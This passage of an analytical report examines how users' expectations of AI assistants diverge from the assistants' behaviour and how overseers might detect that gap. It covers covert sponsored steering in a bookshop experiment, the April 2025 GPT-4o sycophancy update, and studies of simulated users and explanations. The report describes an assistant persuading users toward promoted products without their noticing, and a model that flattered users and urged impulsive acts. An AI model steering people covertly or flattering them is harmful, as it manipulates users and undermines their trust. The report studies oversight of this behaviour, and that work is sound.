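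These results are weak evidence of how often people suspect a hidden aim. The researchers recruited only people who said they had received deceptive responses, and the most common complaints were about oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%). A chatbot can make both mistakes even when it has no hidden aim. Blaming the designers is also ambiguous, since a user may think the designers meant to mislead people or failed to prevent errors.

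### Why users may not report bias

It is tempting to conclude that the 78% who reported no bias in the persuasion version believed the assistant was impartial. The labelled version shows why this doesn't follow. The researchers had told those participants about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, yet 60% still said they hadn't noticed any bias. There are several possible reasons for a "no":

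- Inattention. Half the participants who had a "Sponsored" link in the study by Tang and colleagues missed it. Some of those interviewed by Shi and colleagues were so focused on getting an answer that they overlooked the manipulation around it.
- A narrow question. People may not regard openly labelled advertising as "bias". Similarly, one of Shi's participants said that a chatbot's personal question "crossed a line" but didn't call it manipulative.
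- Indifference. A reader who has found an appealing book may not care that the assistant was promoting it, and may see no reason to complain.
- A mistaken belief about the objective. A reader may have noticed the enthusiastic description and taken it as a sincere judgement that the book suited her.

A rough calculation shows how much the wording could matter. Suppose everyone in the labelled version knew about the promotion, so that 39.9% of people who know about it answer yes. Suppose also that 10.7% of people who suspect nothing answer yes, as in the placement version. The share of people in the persuasion version who knew would then be:

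(22.3 − 10.7) / (39.9 − 10.7) ≈ 40%

The same calculation gives about 13% for the concealed version. The 40% is probably too high, because people who discover a hidden promotion themselves are likely more willing to call it bias than people who were told about it openly. But the true share could still be well above the 11.7-point difference between the persuasion and placement versions. The experiment is strong evidence that an assistant can steer people without their reporting it, but weaker evidence of what they believed about its aims.

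A prediction test could help separate these explanations. The researchers could have the assistant promote one publisher throughout a session, then show participants another reader's request and five possible books. Participants would estimate how likely the assistant was to recommend each book most strongly, and earn money for accuracy. Those who noticed the favouritism should predict it, even if they didn't mind it or didn't call it bias. Those who didn't notice it, or thought the praise was impartial, should base their predictions on the reader's tastes. An open question about why the assistant praised that publisher's books could help distinguish inattention from a mistaken belief that the praise was impartial.

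## Can users' mistaken expectations reveal a problem with the assistant?

In the bookshop experiment, a reader who noticed nothing unusual could not warn anyone. But a developer or regulator can question thousands of users, and their answers may show a pattern that no single user could see. An overseer could therefore measure the behaviour gap regularly and investigate when it is large, growing or concentrated in one group of users or one kind of task.

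For example, an overseer could ask 500 of a retailer's customers each month to predict how the assistant will answer 20 questions, then run the assistant on the same questions. Suppose the average error for questions about mattresses rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Because the overseer has recorded both the predictions and the answers, she can see which changed. If the assistant now recommends the house brand more often and customers' predictions are the same as before, someone may have changed its instructions. If only the predictions changed, something has changed what customers believe.

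An overseer who can measure the assistant's behaviour could compare it directly with the specification. Asking users adds information about which departures matter, because people who hold a false belief may act on it. Users also run into situations that no tester thought of.

The overseer also has to calculate the gap separately for each group. If the error is 0.10 for 95% of customers and 0.50 for the 5% who write in a second language, the overall figure is 0.12, which looks harmless.

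Parts of this system already exist. Developers collect ratings and complaints, try new versions on a few users and have staff test them by hand. Researchers have experimented with diaries and with analysing what users type next. Regular prediction surveys are only a proposal. None of the release checks that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in the accounts discussed below involves asking users to predict anything.

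### When a broken expectation means a wrong objective

A mistaken prediction shows that a user's mental model is wrong, but not necessarily that the assistant is at fault. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) formally defines when an agent's objective is at fault. A person writes a reward that they believe will make the agent behave as they want, and the reward is misspecified if behaviour that is optimal for it breaks the person's expectations.

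The definition uses two models of the task, one of what the person believes the agent's actions will lead to and one of what those actions really lead to. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent should be in a given state. The quantity x(s) is how often a policy takes the agent to state s, with later visits counting for less. "Never go there" is written as x(s) = 0, and "get there at some point" as x(s) > 0. The person accepts a reward if every policy they think the agent might choose would meet all their expectations in their own model. An accepted reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real task breaks at least one expectation.

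Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate this with an agent that can press one of two switches. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing more once it gets there. The supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state, but she has confused the switches. She thinks the left one is safe, when in fact the right one is. She can reward the agent in three ways:

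| Reward | What the supervisor predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| More for the left switch | Safe | Unsafe |
| More for the right switch | Unsafe | Safe |
| The same for both | Could be either | Could be either |

The only reward the supervisor will accept, in the top row, sends the agent to the unsafe state. The reward in the middle row works, but she would reject it as a mistake. So no single "true" reward is right both in her model and in reality. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that an agent should try to work out the expectations behind the reward instead of searching for a true one, because "reach the safe state" means the same in both models.

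The example works only if the reward is attached to the switches. If the supervisor could reward the agent for arriving at the safe state, that reward would be right in both models. Developers of assistants often face a similar limit, because raters can reward an answer for its content but rarely see what happened to the person who followed it.

Applying the definition to a shop also requires deciding whose expectations count. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's account, the person with the expectations also writes the reward, whereas a shopper has no say in the assistant's objective. When the assistant recommends the house brand as instructed, it does what the retailer expected but surprises the shopper. Her surprise is evidence of a wrong objective only if the assistant should be serving her, which the definition doesn't determine.

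Mechergui and Sreedharan also built an agent that asks questions. It uses the reward and the person's model to list states the person might want it to reach or avoid. If it can't find a plan that satisfies the whole list, it asks about the states causing the conflict. In simulated grid worlds, it needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the world. A simplified version of an older method, which asks nothing, broke about one to six expectations on average. But the computer supplied the correct answers, and the agent knew the person's model from the start. For an assistant with millions of users, finding out what they believe is a large part of the problem.

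### Complaints and users' own audits

Complaints cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and they can reveal faults that its tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what happened in spring 2026, when users complained that the company's coding assistant had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, it reduced the amount of reasoning that the assistant did by default.
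- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to be brief, which made the assistant's code worse.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the faults. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April, and it credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples.

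In this case, the behaviour gap arose because the policy changed while users' expectations stayed the same. The complaints were correct, but it took weeks to act on them, and specific examples helped more than general dissatisfaction. Privacy can make such investigations harder. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying, about an earlier set of bugs, that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

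Some users investigate for themselves. In a blog post about the Claude Code complaints, ice-ice-bear (2026) mentions an outside analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,000 tool calls (the assistant's requests to, for example, run a command or open a file). The blogger credits such audits with putting pressure on the company, but warns that reports made just after a change mix real faults with confirmation bias.

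A heavy user of a coding assistant has thousands of records to analyse, but a shopper may have only one conversation, so shoppers would have to pool their records to see a pattern. Suppose 200 of them did this and found that the house brand came first in 160 conversations, though that brand made up only a tenth of the stock. They still wouldn't know why, since the house brand might simply be the best value. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

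### Misalignment diaries

Diaries can capture smaller surprises that users wouldn't bother to report. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, gave a "misalignment diary" to 12 people who used language models for research, two weeks before a workshop. Each entry covered what the person was trying to do, where the response differed from what they expected, what they did about it and how it turned out.

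Many entries described plain errors, such as invented authors and sources. Others described subtler problems. One participant asked a broad question about publications on antislavery movements and received mostly American material. Another found that ChatGPT presented its code fixes as certain to work when they didn't. A few participants reported no misalignment.

Diaries are a good source of questions for later surveys, because a researcher designing a prediction survey might never have thought to ask about American material. They are less useful for measuring the gap. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately defined misalignment broadly, as any moment when the response didn't quite fit the situation, so the entries mix failed predictions with unmet wishes. Asking people to write down a prediction before they read each answer would help separate the two.

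Diaries also depend on what people notice. The participant who saw the American slant presumably knew about movements in other countries. A shopper who assumes the assistant's recommendation is impartial wouldn't record a problem with it.

### What users ask for next

A user's next message often shows what was missing from the answer. For example, a shopper who responds to a recommendation with "I meant under £150" wanted something cheaper. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such messages to build a test called ExpectBench. They selected 12,000 of 4.8 million real conversations and extracted 34,876 statements of what users had hoped to get, an average of 2.91 per conversation.

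Six models then answered users' queries, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer met the user's expectations. As a check, people rated answers against 283 of the expectations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.963. GPT-4o, which was also one of the six models being rated, had the highest average score, 2.72. The other five, all small open models, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. Models generally did better on coherence and consistency than on practicality and following the user's constraints.

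The researchers also asked the models to predict what the user would want, given only the query. Even with ten guesses, the best model predicted only about 40% of the expectations.

The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues built the test. It includes only things users asked for because an earlier answer lacked them, so it leaves out wishes that the earlier answer satisfied. Some users may also have thought of a requirement only after seeing that answer.

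To improve the scores, Li and colleagues developed a method called LENS. An auxiliary model reads the query and produces a numerical representation of what the user probably wants. A small network converts this into a form that the main model uses when it answers. Only the small network needs training. LENS raised the average score from 2.17 to 2.37 for one model and from 2.39 to 2.50 for another. Conventional training on answers written to satisfy the expectations reached 2.33 and 2.44, only slightly lower than LENS.

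ExpectBench measures what users wanted rather than what they predicted. Someone who writes "shorter, please" may have expected a long answer. A shopper who is happy with a biased recommendation has no reason to send a correction. An overseer could still use a sudden rise in corrections on one subject to decide where to look for problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' satisfaction can hide a problem that a few experts sense. OpenAI described such a case in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

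The checks before release had mostly looked good. The model did well on sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

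OpenAI then spent two days monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It thanked everyone who had spoken up, but neither account gives the number of complaints or describes their content.

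The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users' approval probably helped to cause the problem and then to hide it when a few users tried the new version.

The testers' unease was closer to a behaviour gap. They knew OpenAI's specification well, so they had a clear idea of how the model should respond, and this version felt different. That doesn't mean a developer should stop every release that makes a tester uneasy. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel this way about updates that turn out to be fine, so it is hard to say how reliable a warning their unease was.

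A prediction survey might have caught the change. Suppose users had estimated a 30% chance that ChatGPT would endorse an impulsive plan to quit a job, while the old version did so 35% of the time and the new one 70%. The gap would have grown from 5 points to 40, even if everyone who tried the new version enjoyed it. But the survey would have had to include that question, and OpenAI's release checks had not covered sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and let some users try new versions early.

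### How many reports amount to evidence?

A single report of bias is weak evidence, because some people report bias even when there is none. Suppose 14.6% of users report bias when an assistant is steering them, as in the concealed version of the bookshop, and 10% do so when it isn't, which is an assumed figure. Suppose also that 5% of assistants steer their users. By Bayes' rule:

P(steering | one report) = (0.05 × 0.146) / (0.05 × 0.146 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.07

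One report therefore raises the probability of steering from 5% to about 7%. An overseer who investigated an assistant after a single report would find no steering about 13 times out of 14.

Reports from many users of the same assistant are much more informative. Among 1,000 users, the overseer should expect 146 reports if the assistant is steering them and 100 if it isn't. Without steering, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 9.5 reports, so the difference of 46 is nearly five standard deviations.

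If the overseer investigated whenever at least 123 of an assistant's 1,000 users reported bias, she would catch about 98% of the assistants that steer and wrongly suspect about 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 assistants, she would investigate about 49 of the 50 that steer and 10 of the 950 that don't, so about five investigations in six would find an assistant that steers.

This result assumes, among other things, that the overseer asks all 1,000 users directly, as in the bookshop study. Far fewer people would complain unprompted. The table shows how the result changes if some of the other assumptions are wrong.

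| Assumption | Reports without steering | Reports with steering | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 146 | 4.8 |
| 11.7% report bias without steering | 117 | 146 | 2.9 |
| Only 11.2% report bias with steering | 100 | 112 | 1.3 |
| Reports have a correlation of 0.01 | 100 | 146 | 1.5 |

The 11.7% comes from the bookshop's search version, which did not try to persuade people. The 11.2% is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the 14.6% figure. Both figures come from groups of only about 400 people, so a real overseer would need larger samples just to establish these rates.

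Correlation matters because users' reports may share a cause. For example, a news story about hidden advertising could make thousands of people suspicious in the same week. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' reports, the variance of the total of 1,000 reports is 1 + 999ρ times what it would be if the reports were independent. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in individual users, more than triples the standard deviation.

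An overseer can avoid some of these problems by randomly giving half the users a version of the assistant without the retailer's instruction. A news story would then affect both halves equally, and the overseer wouldn't need to assume a baseline. Comparing this month's reports with last month's is easier, but it can't reveal steering that began when the assistant launched.

The content of the reports can also help, because a real shop would probably promote the same brand to everyone. If 40 of the 146 reports named the same brand, the overseer would know which brand to investigate first.

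### When the gap misleads

A false belief that everyone shares may produce no complaints. If all the shoppers think the assistant is impartial, and the house-brand machine works, nobody has a reason to object. A prediction survey can still reveal the gap, because it doesn't rely on users noticing it. But the survey can miss a false belief about the assistant's objective, because shoppers may correctly predict that the assistant will recommend the house brand and think the reason is quality. The survey therefore needs to include cases where the house-brand machine is clearly worse.

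Harmless behaviour can also cause a large gap, as with the model that wrote only one haiku because its developer had told it to. The gap can also grow when an assistant becomes more accurate than people realise. A large gap is therefore a reason for the overseer to check whether the behaviour harms anyone or breaks the specification.

Users' expectations adapt to bad behaviour. Suppose an assistant puts a sponsored product first 60% of the time, and over a year users' average estimate of that rate rises from 20% to 55%. The gap falls from 40 points to 5, which would look like an improvement even though the assistant hasn't changed. Publishing users' beliefs and the assistant's behaviour alongside the gap would make it obvious that only the beliefs had changed.

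For the same reason, a small gap doesn't show that an assistant is safe. People may have resigned themselves to its flattery or advertising. The cover-letter experiment also showed that understanding an assistant doesn't always help people catch its errors. An overseer should therefore treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, but should never rule out an investigation because the gap is small.

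### Could simulated users stand in for people?

Surveying hundreds of people every month is slow and expensive, so developers may want to use language models in place of users. So far, the models have been poor substitutes. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested them on a task in which people read the beginning of an AI's answer and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. An earlier study had reported how often people relied on the AI in five subjects, at three levels of confidence in its wording.

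The most accurate simulated user was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged the differences between subjects by an average of 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. One very small model always chose to look the answer up. The largest model Wang and Hu tested had 72 billion parameters, so current frontier models might do better.

Simulated users also complain too little, which is a serious weakness when complaints are used to detect problems with the assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without objecting. They also gave higher ratings than people did. On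 a 0–100 scale of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Simulated users may be least reliable when a problem affects only one group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users worked worst as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They also made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

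Real users also behave in more varied ways than simulated ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations into 500 types by user behavior and compared how common each type was among real users and among 24 simulators. Their measure, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. For coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. The differences were generally larger for writing tasks. Two simulators that behaved differently matched real users more closely when combined than either did alone.

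Newer models haven't removed the problem. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated users with models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 to study when users treat an assistant as having a mind. How often the simulated users did so, and which personality traits made it more likely, depended heavily on which model simulated them. An overseer who switched models could therefore see a sudden change in users' apparent beliefs. Yan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test on people.

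None of these five studies asked simulated users to predict what an assistant would do, so they don't directly test a simulated prediction survey. There is reason to doubt that one would work, because the survey is meant to find people's mistakes, and a language model may know things about assistants that most people don't, or make different mistakes. Simulated users could still help an overseer find confusing questions and test the analysis before paying real people to take part.

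## Do explanations, labels and instruction correct users' beliefs?

Once an overseer has found a gap, the developer can change the assistant or try to correct users' beliefs about it, usually with explanations, labels or lessons. These can improve at least three things, which don't always improve together: felt understanding (how well users think they understand the assistant), prediction (how accurately they forecast what it will do) and oversight (how well they catch and fix its mistakes). A shopper might feel that an explanation makes sense of the assistant and still fail to predict when it will recommend the house brand. Or she might predict that correctly but still buy the worse machine because she can't tell which one is worse.

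### Model reconciliation

Planning researchers have a precise account of how to correct an observer's beliefs. In model reconciliation, an agent keeps its plan and corrects the beliefs that make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues describe this with two models. One is the agent's own model of the task, which covers the situation, its goals and what its actions do. The other is the observer's understanding of the same things. An explanation is complete if, once the observer accepts its corrections:

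cost of the agent's plan = lowest cost of any plan, both judged by the observer's corrected model

Suppose a customer who has just paid for a vacuum cleaner asks the shop's AI assistant to send it to a different address. The assistant refuses but offers to cancel the order so that she can place it again.

| Option | Customer's belief | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant changes the address | 1 step | Not possible |
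| A member of staff changes it | 2 steps | Not possible |
| Cancel and order again | 3 steps | 3 steps |

There are four things she doesn't know:

- An anti-fraud rule stops the assistant from changing an address after payment.
- The staff who can override the rule have gone home.
- The assistant can't see her card number.
- The vacuum cleaner will come from a different warehouse than usual.

The assistant can find the smallest complete explanation by testing each correction alone, then each pair, and so on. Telling the customer only about the anti-fraud rule isn't enough, because she would still think that a member of staff could change the address in two steps. If she learns only that the staff have gone home, she'll still expect the assistant to change it in one step. Once she knows both facts, cancelling is the shortest option left and the refusal makes sense. The assistant can leave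 out the card number and the warehouse because they are irrelevant.

A later explanation can undo an earlier one. If the assistant mentions the next day that the courier can redirect parcels in one step, its refusal will look wrong again, unless it adds that the courier doesn't redirect vacuum cleaners. Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that remains valid whatever the agent explains later.

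The researchers tested these ideas with people in a mock search-and-rescue task. In one study, 22 participants played the robot and explained its routes to a teammate who had a faulty map. When participants only had to show that a route was correct and the best available, they mostly corrected every difference between the two maps. When they were also asked to use as little information as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation.

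In the other study, 27 participants played a commander whose map might be wrong. They judged whether the robot's route was the best one or just workable, and could give up a few points for an explanation. Those who asked for one were overwhelmingly right, but the study doesn't report how often they would have been right without it. Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map. Evidently people often can't work out the best plan from what they believe, or aren't sure that they have, although the formula assumes they can.

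### Working out what the user has wrong

The researchers had drawn the commanders' maps, so the robot knew exactly what was wrong with them. A real assistant has to infer the user's mental model, which is the main difficulty with model reconciliation. If the shop's AI assistant wrongly assumes that the customer knows the staff have gone home, it will mention only the anti-fraud rule, and she will wonder why it doesn't fetch someone.

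*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a wrong guess of this kind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for doing one thing rather than another that the user might have expected. In one scenario, an agent flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation gave the reason for doing this rather than tossing the pancake in the air. The explanation therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip. The researchers suspect that some participants had never expected the agent to toss the pancake, and so were not wondering why it didn't.

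Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer only the mistaken belief that matters. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't pick up the "greenish cup", the language model identifies the action and the object, then checks the robot's records in this order:

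1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Can it already do what the user asked?
3. Has it located the object in the room?
4. Is some condition for the action unmet?

The robot explains the first mismatch it finds. If the robot is the one that is wrong, the user can tell it so, for example by saying that a drawer it has recorded as open is closed, and the robot can correct its records.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 simulated episodes, running each three times. Its explanations were always correct when the robot hadn't located an object. Its explanations of unmet conditions were correct 79% of the time. Some mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the figure to 92%. Besch and colleagues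 haven't yet run a user study, so they haven't tested whether the explanations would correct anyone's beliefs.

The method depends on the user asking a question. Someone who asks why the robot can't pick up the green cup evidently believes there is a green cup it could pick up. But a shopper who assumes a recommendation is impartial has no reason to ask about it, so the assistant would have to raise the subject itself, and the retailer may have told it not to.

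### Explanations and felt understanding

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. The study found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones.

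That study was small. Bad explanations can also reduce trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, full explanations also lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

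A larger experiment measured what people learned as well as how they felt. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age for someone to start claiming a US Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, a third of the participants saw a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third saw an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw only the right answer. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

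| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

The right answers came from an online calculator, so the test also measured how well people could predict the calculator. People who had seen useful explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen empty ones. But the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, and an individual's satisfaction with it was almost unrelated to their score. A developer who surveyed only satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations. People who had seen empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who had seen none, so adding an explanation does not always increase satisfaction.

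People may trust a system more simply because they feel they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts meant to explain an AI's decisions, with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised their ratings of their understanding and trust, and trust rose most among those whose sense of understanding rose most. However, Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated their understanding of an AI system lower after taking a test on it.

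### Explanations and prediction

Chatbots' explanations of their own answers seem to raise people's confidence more than they improve people's predictions. In the experiment described earlier, in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points. The participants' notes in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the next question, but did harm when they contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to it. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

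The same study also used language models as predictors, and they gained far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. Researchers often test explanations on language models because it's cheaper than recruiting people, so they may overestimate how much the explanations would help users.

Even for language models, the results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of every model it tested helped another model predict its answers to related questions. The explanations also contained information that an outside observer couldn't supply. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for two Qwen models with any of the five other models that made the predictions. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained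 models confidently made specific claims that were often wrong. The second paper suggests that the results may differ because the two studies used different tasks.

How much explanations help seems to depend on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that explanations improved predictions of how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. A retailer's assistant might be an even harder case, since the retailer may instruct it not to reveal the real reason for a recommendation.

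### Explanations and oversight

To help with oversight, an explanation needs to make people rely on an assistant less when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a similar result for numerical estimates, where explanations led people to give ChatGPT's advice more weight, but less so when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. People can therefore use an explanation to catch mistakes if it contains signs of them, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may contain none.

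In a loan-approval study reported in *Watching AI Think* (2026), conversational explanations increased understanding and trust more than conventional ones, but also made people rely too much on the AI.

People may defer to an AI even when they know it lacks information they have. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire job candidates, first alone and then after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. Some participants saw the AI's reasoning, and others saw only a message that it was thinking.

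| AI's reasoning | Agreed with the AI, last 20 candidates | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more and benefited less from information only they had. They may have benefited less partly because seeing the reasoning had already slightly improved their accuracy on the first 20 candidates, leaving less room for improvement. But everyone had been told the relevant fact about the AI, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the extra agreement. Similarly, the bookshop's labels made more people notice the promotion but didn't clearly reduce how many chose a sponsored book.

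### The cover-letter experiment

The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether people who understand an assistant better also oversee it better. The researchers randomly assigned 48 participants who knew little about AI writing assistants to watch one of two videos. A four-minute video explained how to use the assistant. A nine-minute video also explained how it worked, for example that a language model produces a list of suggestions and the software then filters it. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a letter for a customer-service job. Whenever they asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions for continuing the text, and two in every five contained a planted error.

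The table gives averages for the 24 people in each group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of video had no effect.

| Measure | Short video | Long video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant answered correctly (of 7) | 5.17 | 6.08 | 0.002 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
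| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |

The people who saw the long video tended to find the assistant easier to use. But in a 300-word letter, they accepted about three flawed suggestions, compared with about two in the other group. The grammar checker Grammarly also proposed more corrections per word for their finished letters, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (t(46) = 2.32, p < 0.05).

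Neither group accepted suggestions blindly. If participants had chosen at random, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have been flawed, and the actual share was lower in both groups. In interviews, participants from both groups said they had noticed errors. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the relevance, clarity and tone of their letters.

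There are several reasons to be cautious about the finding that more understanding led to more errors:

- The researchers had predicted the opposite, and a pilot with eight people had pointed the opposite way. In the pilot, 11% of the suggestions accepted after the long video were flawed, compared with 22% after the short one.
- With 24 people per group, the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in Grammarly corrections of about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, so the effect could be tiny or very large.
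- Sixteen people in the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with ten in the other. After the researchers adjusted for this, neither measure of accepting flawed suggestions differed significantly (p = 0.073 per word and 0.132 for the share). They reported no such adjustment for the finished letters.
- The ease-of-use result doesn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they were comparing five kinds of rating.

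The reason for the extra errors is also uncertain. Rismani and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the assistant too much, but their survey included no questions about trust. The longer video may instead have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it failed to answer correctly whether the assistant relied on AI, while everyone in the other group answered correctly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that teaching people how an assistant works doesn't reliably improve their oversight, but only weak evidence that it makes oversight worse.

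### Teaching people where an assistant fails

A lesson can instead cover the kinds of question an assistant gets wrong. In one study, people learned about GPT-3.5's weaknesses but did no better at answering exam questions with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

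coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

If a shop's assistant makes 100 errors, 30 of them on warranty questions, and answers 60 other warranty questions correctly, warranties have a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 0.5. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three on any topic that meets it.

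On a set of school mathematics problems, five topics met this standard for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one topic met it for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2% of its errors. There may therefore be less to teach users about a better model, because its remaining errors are more scattered. Automatic methods for finding such patterns had mixed success, so some lessons may also have taught people the wrong things.

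The results also depended on the outcome measured. In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching helped people anticipate when the model would fail, though it had not improved the joint accuracy of people and model on the same task. As Steyvers and colleagues also found, people who rightly doubt an answer may not know a better one. In that case, better prediction improves results only if people can consult another source, such as a textbook or a colleague.

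General AI literacy courses usually have goals other than correcting users' beliefs about what an assistant does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The paper recommends measuring what students do as well as what they say about themselves. But a student who learns to challenge every answer may be no better at predicting which answers are wrong.

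Self-ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants role-play the training of a language model and say in a survey whether they agree with statements such as "I realize if AI is influencing me in my everyday decisions". Many of the bookshop customers who noticed no bias might have agreed with that statement.

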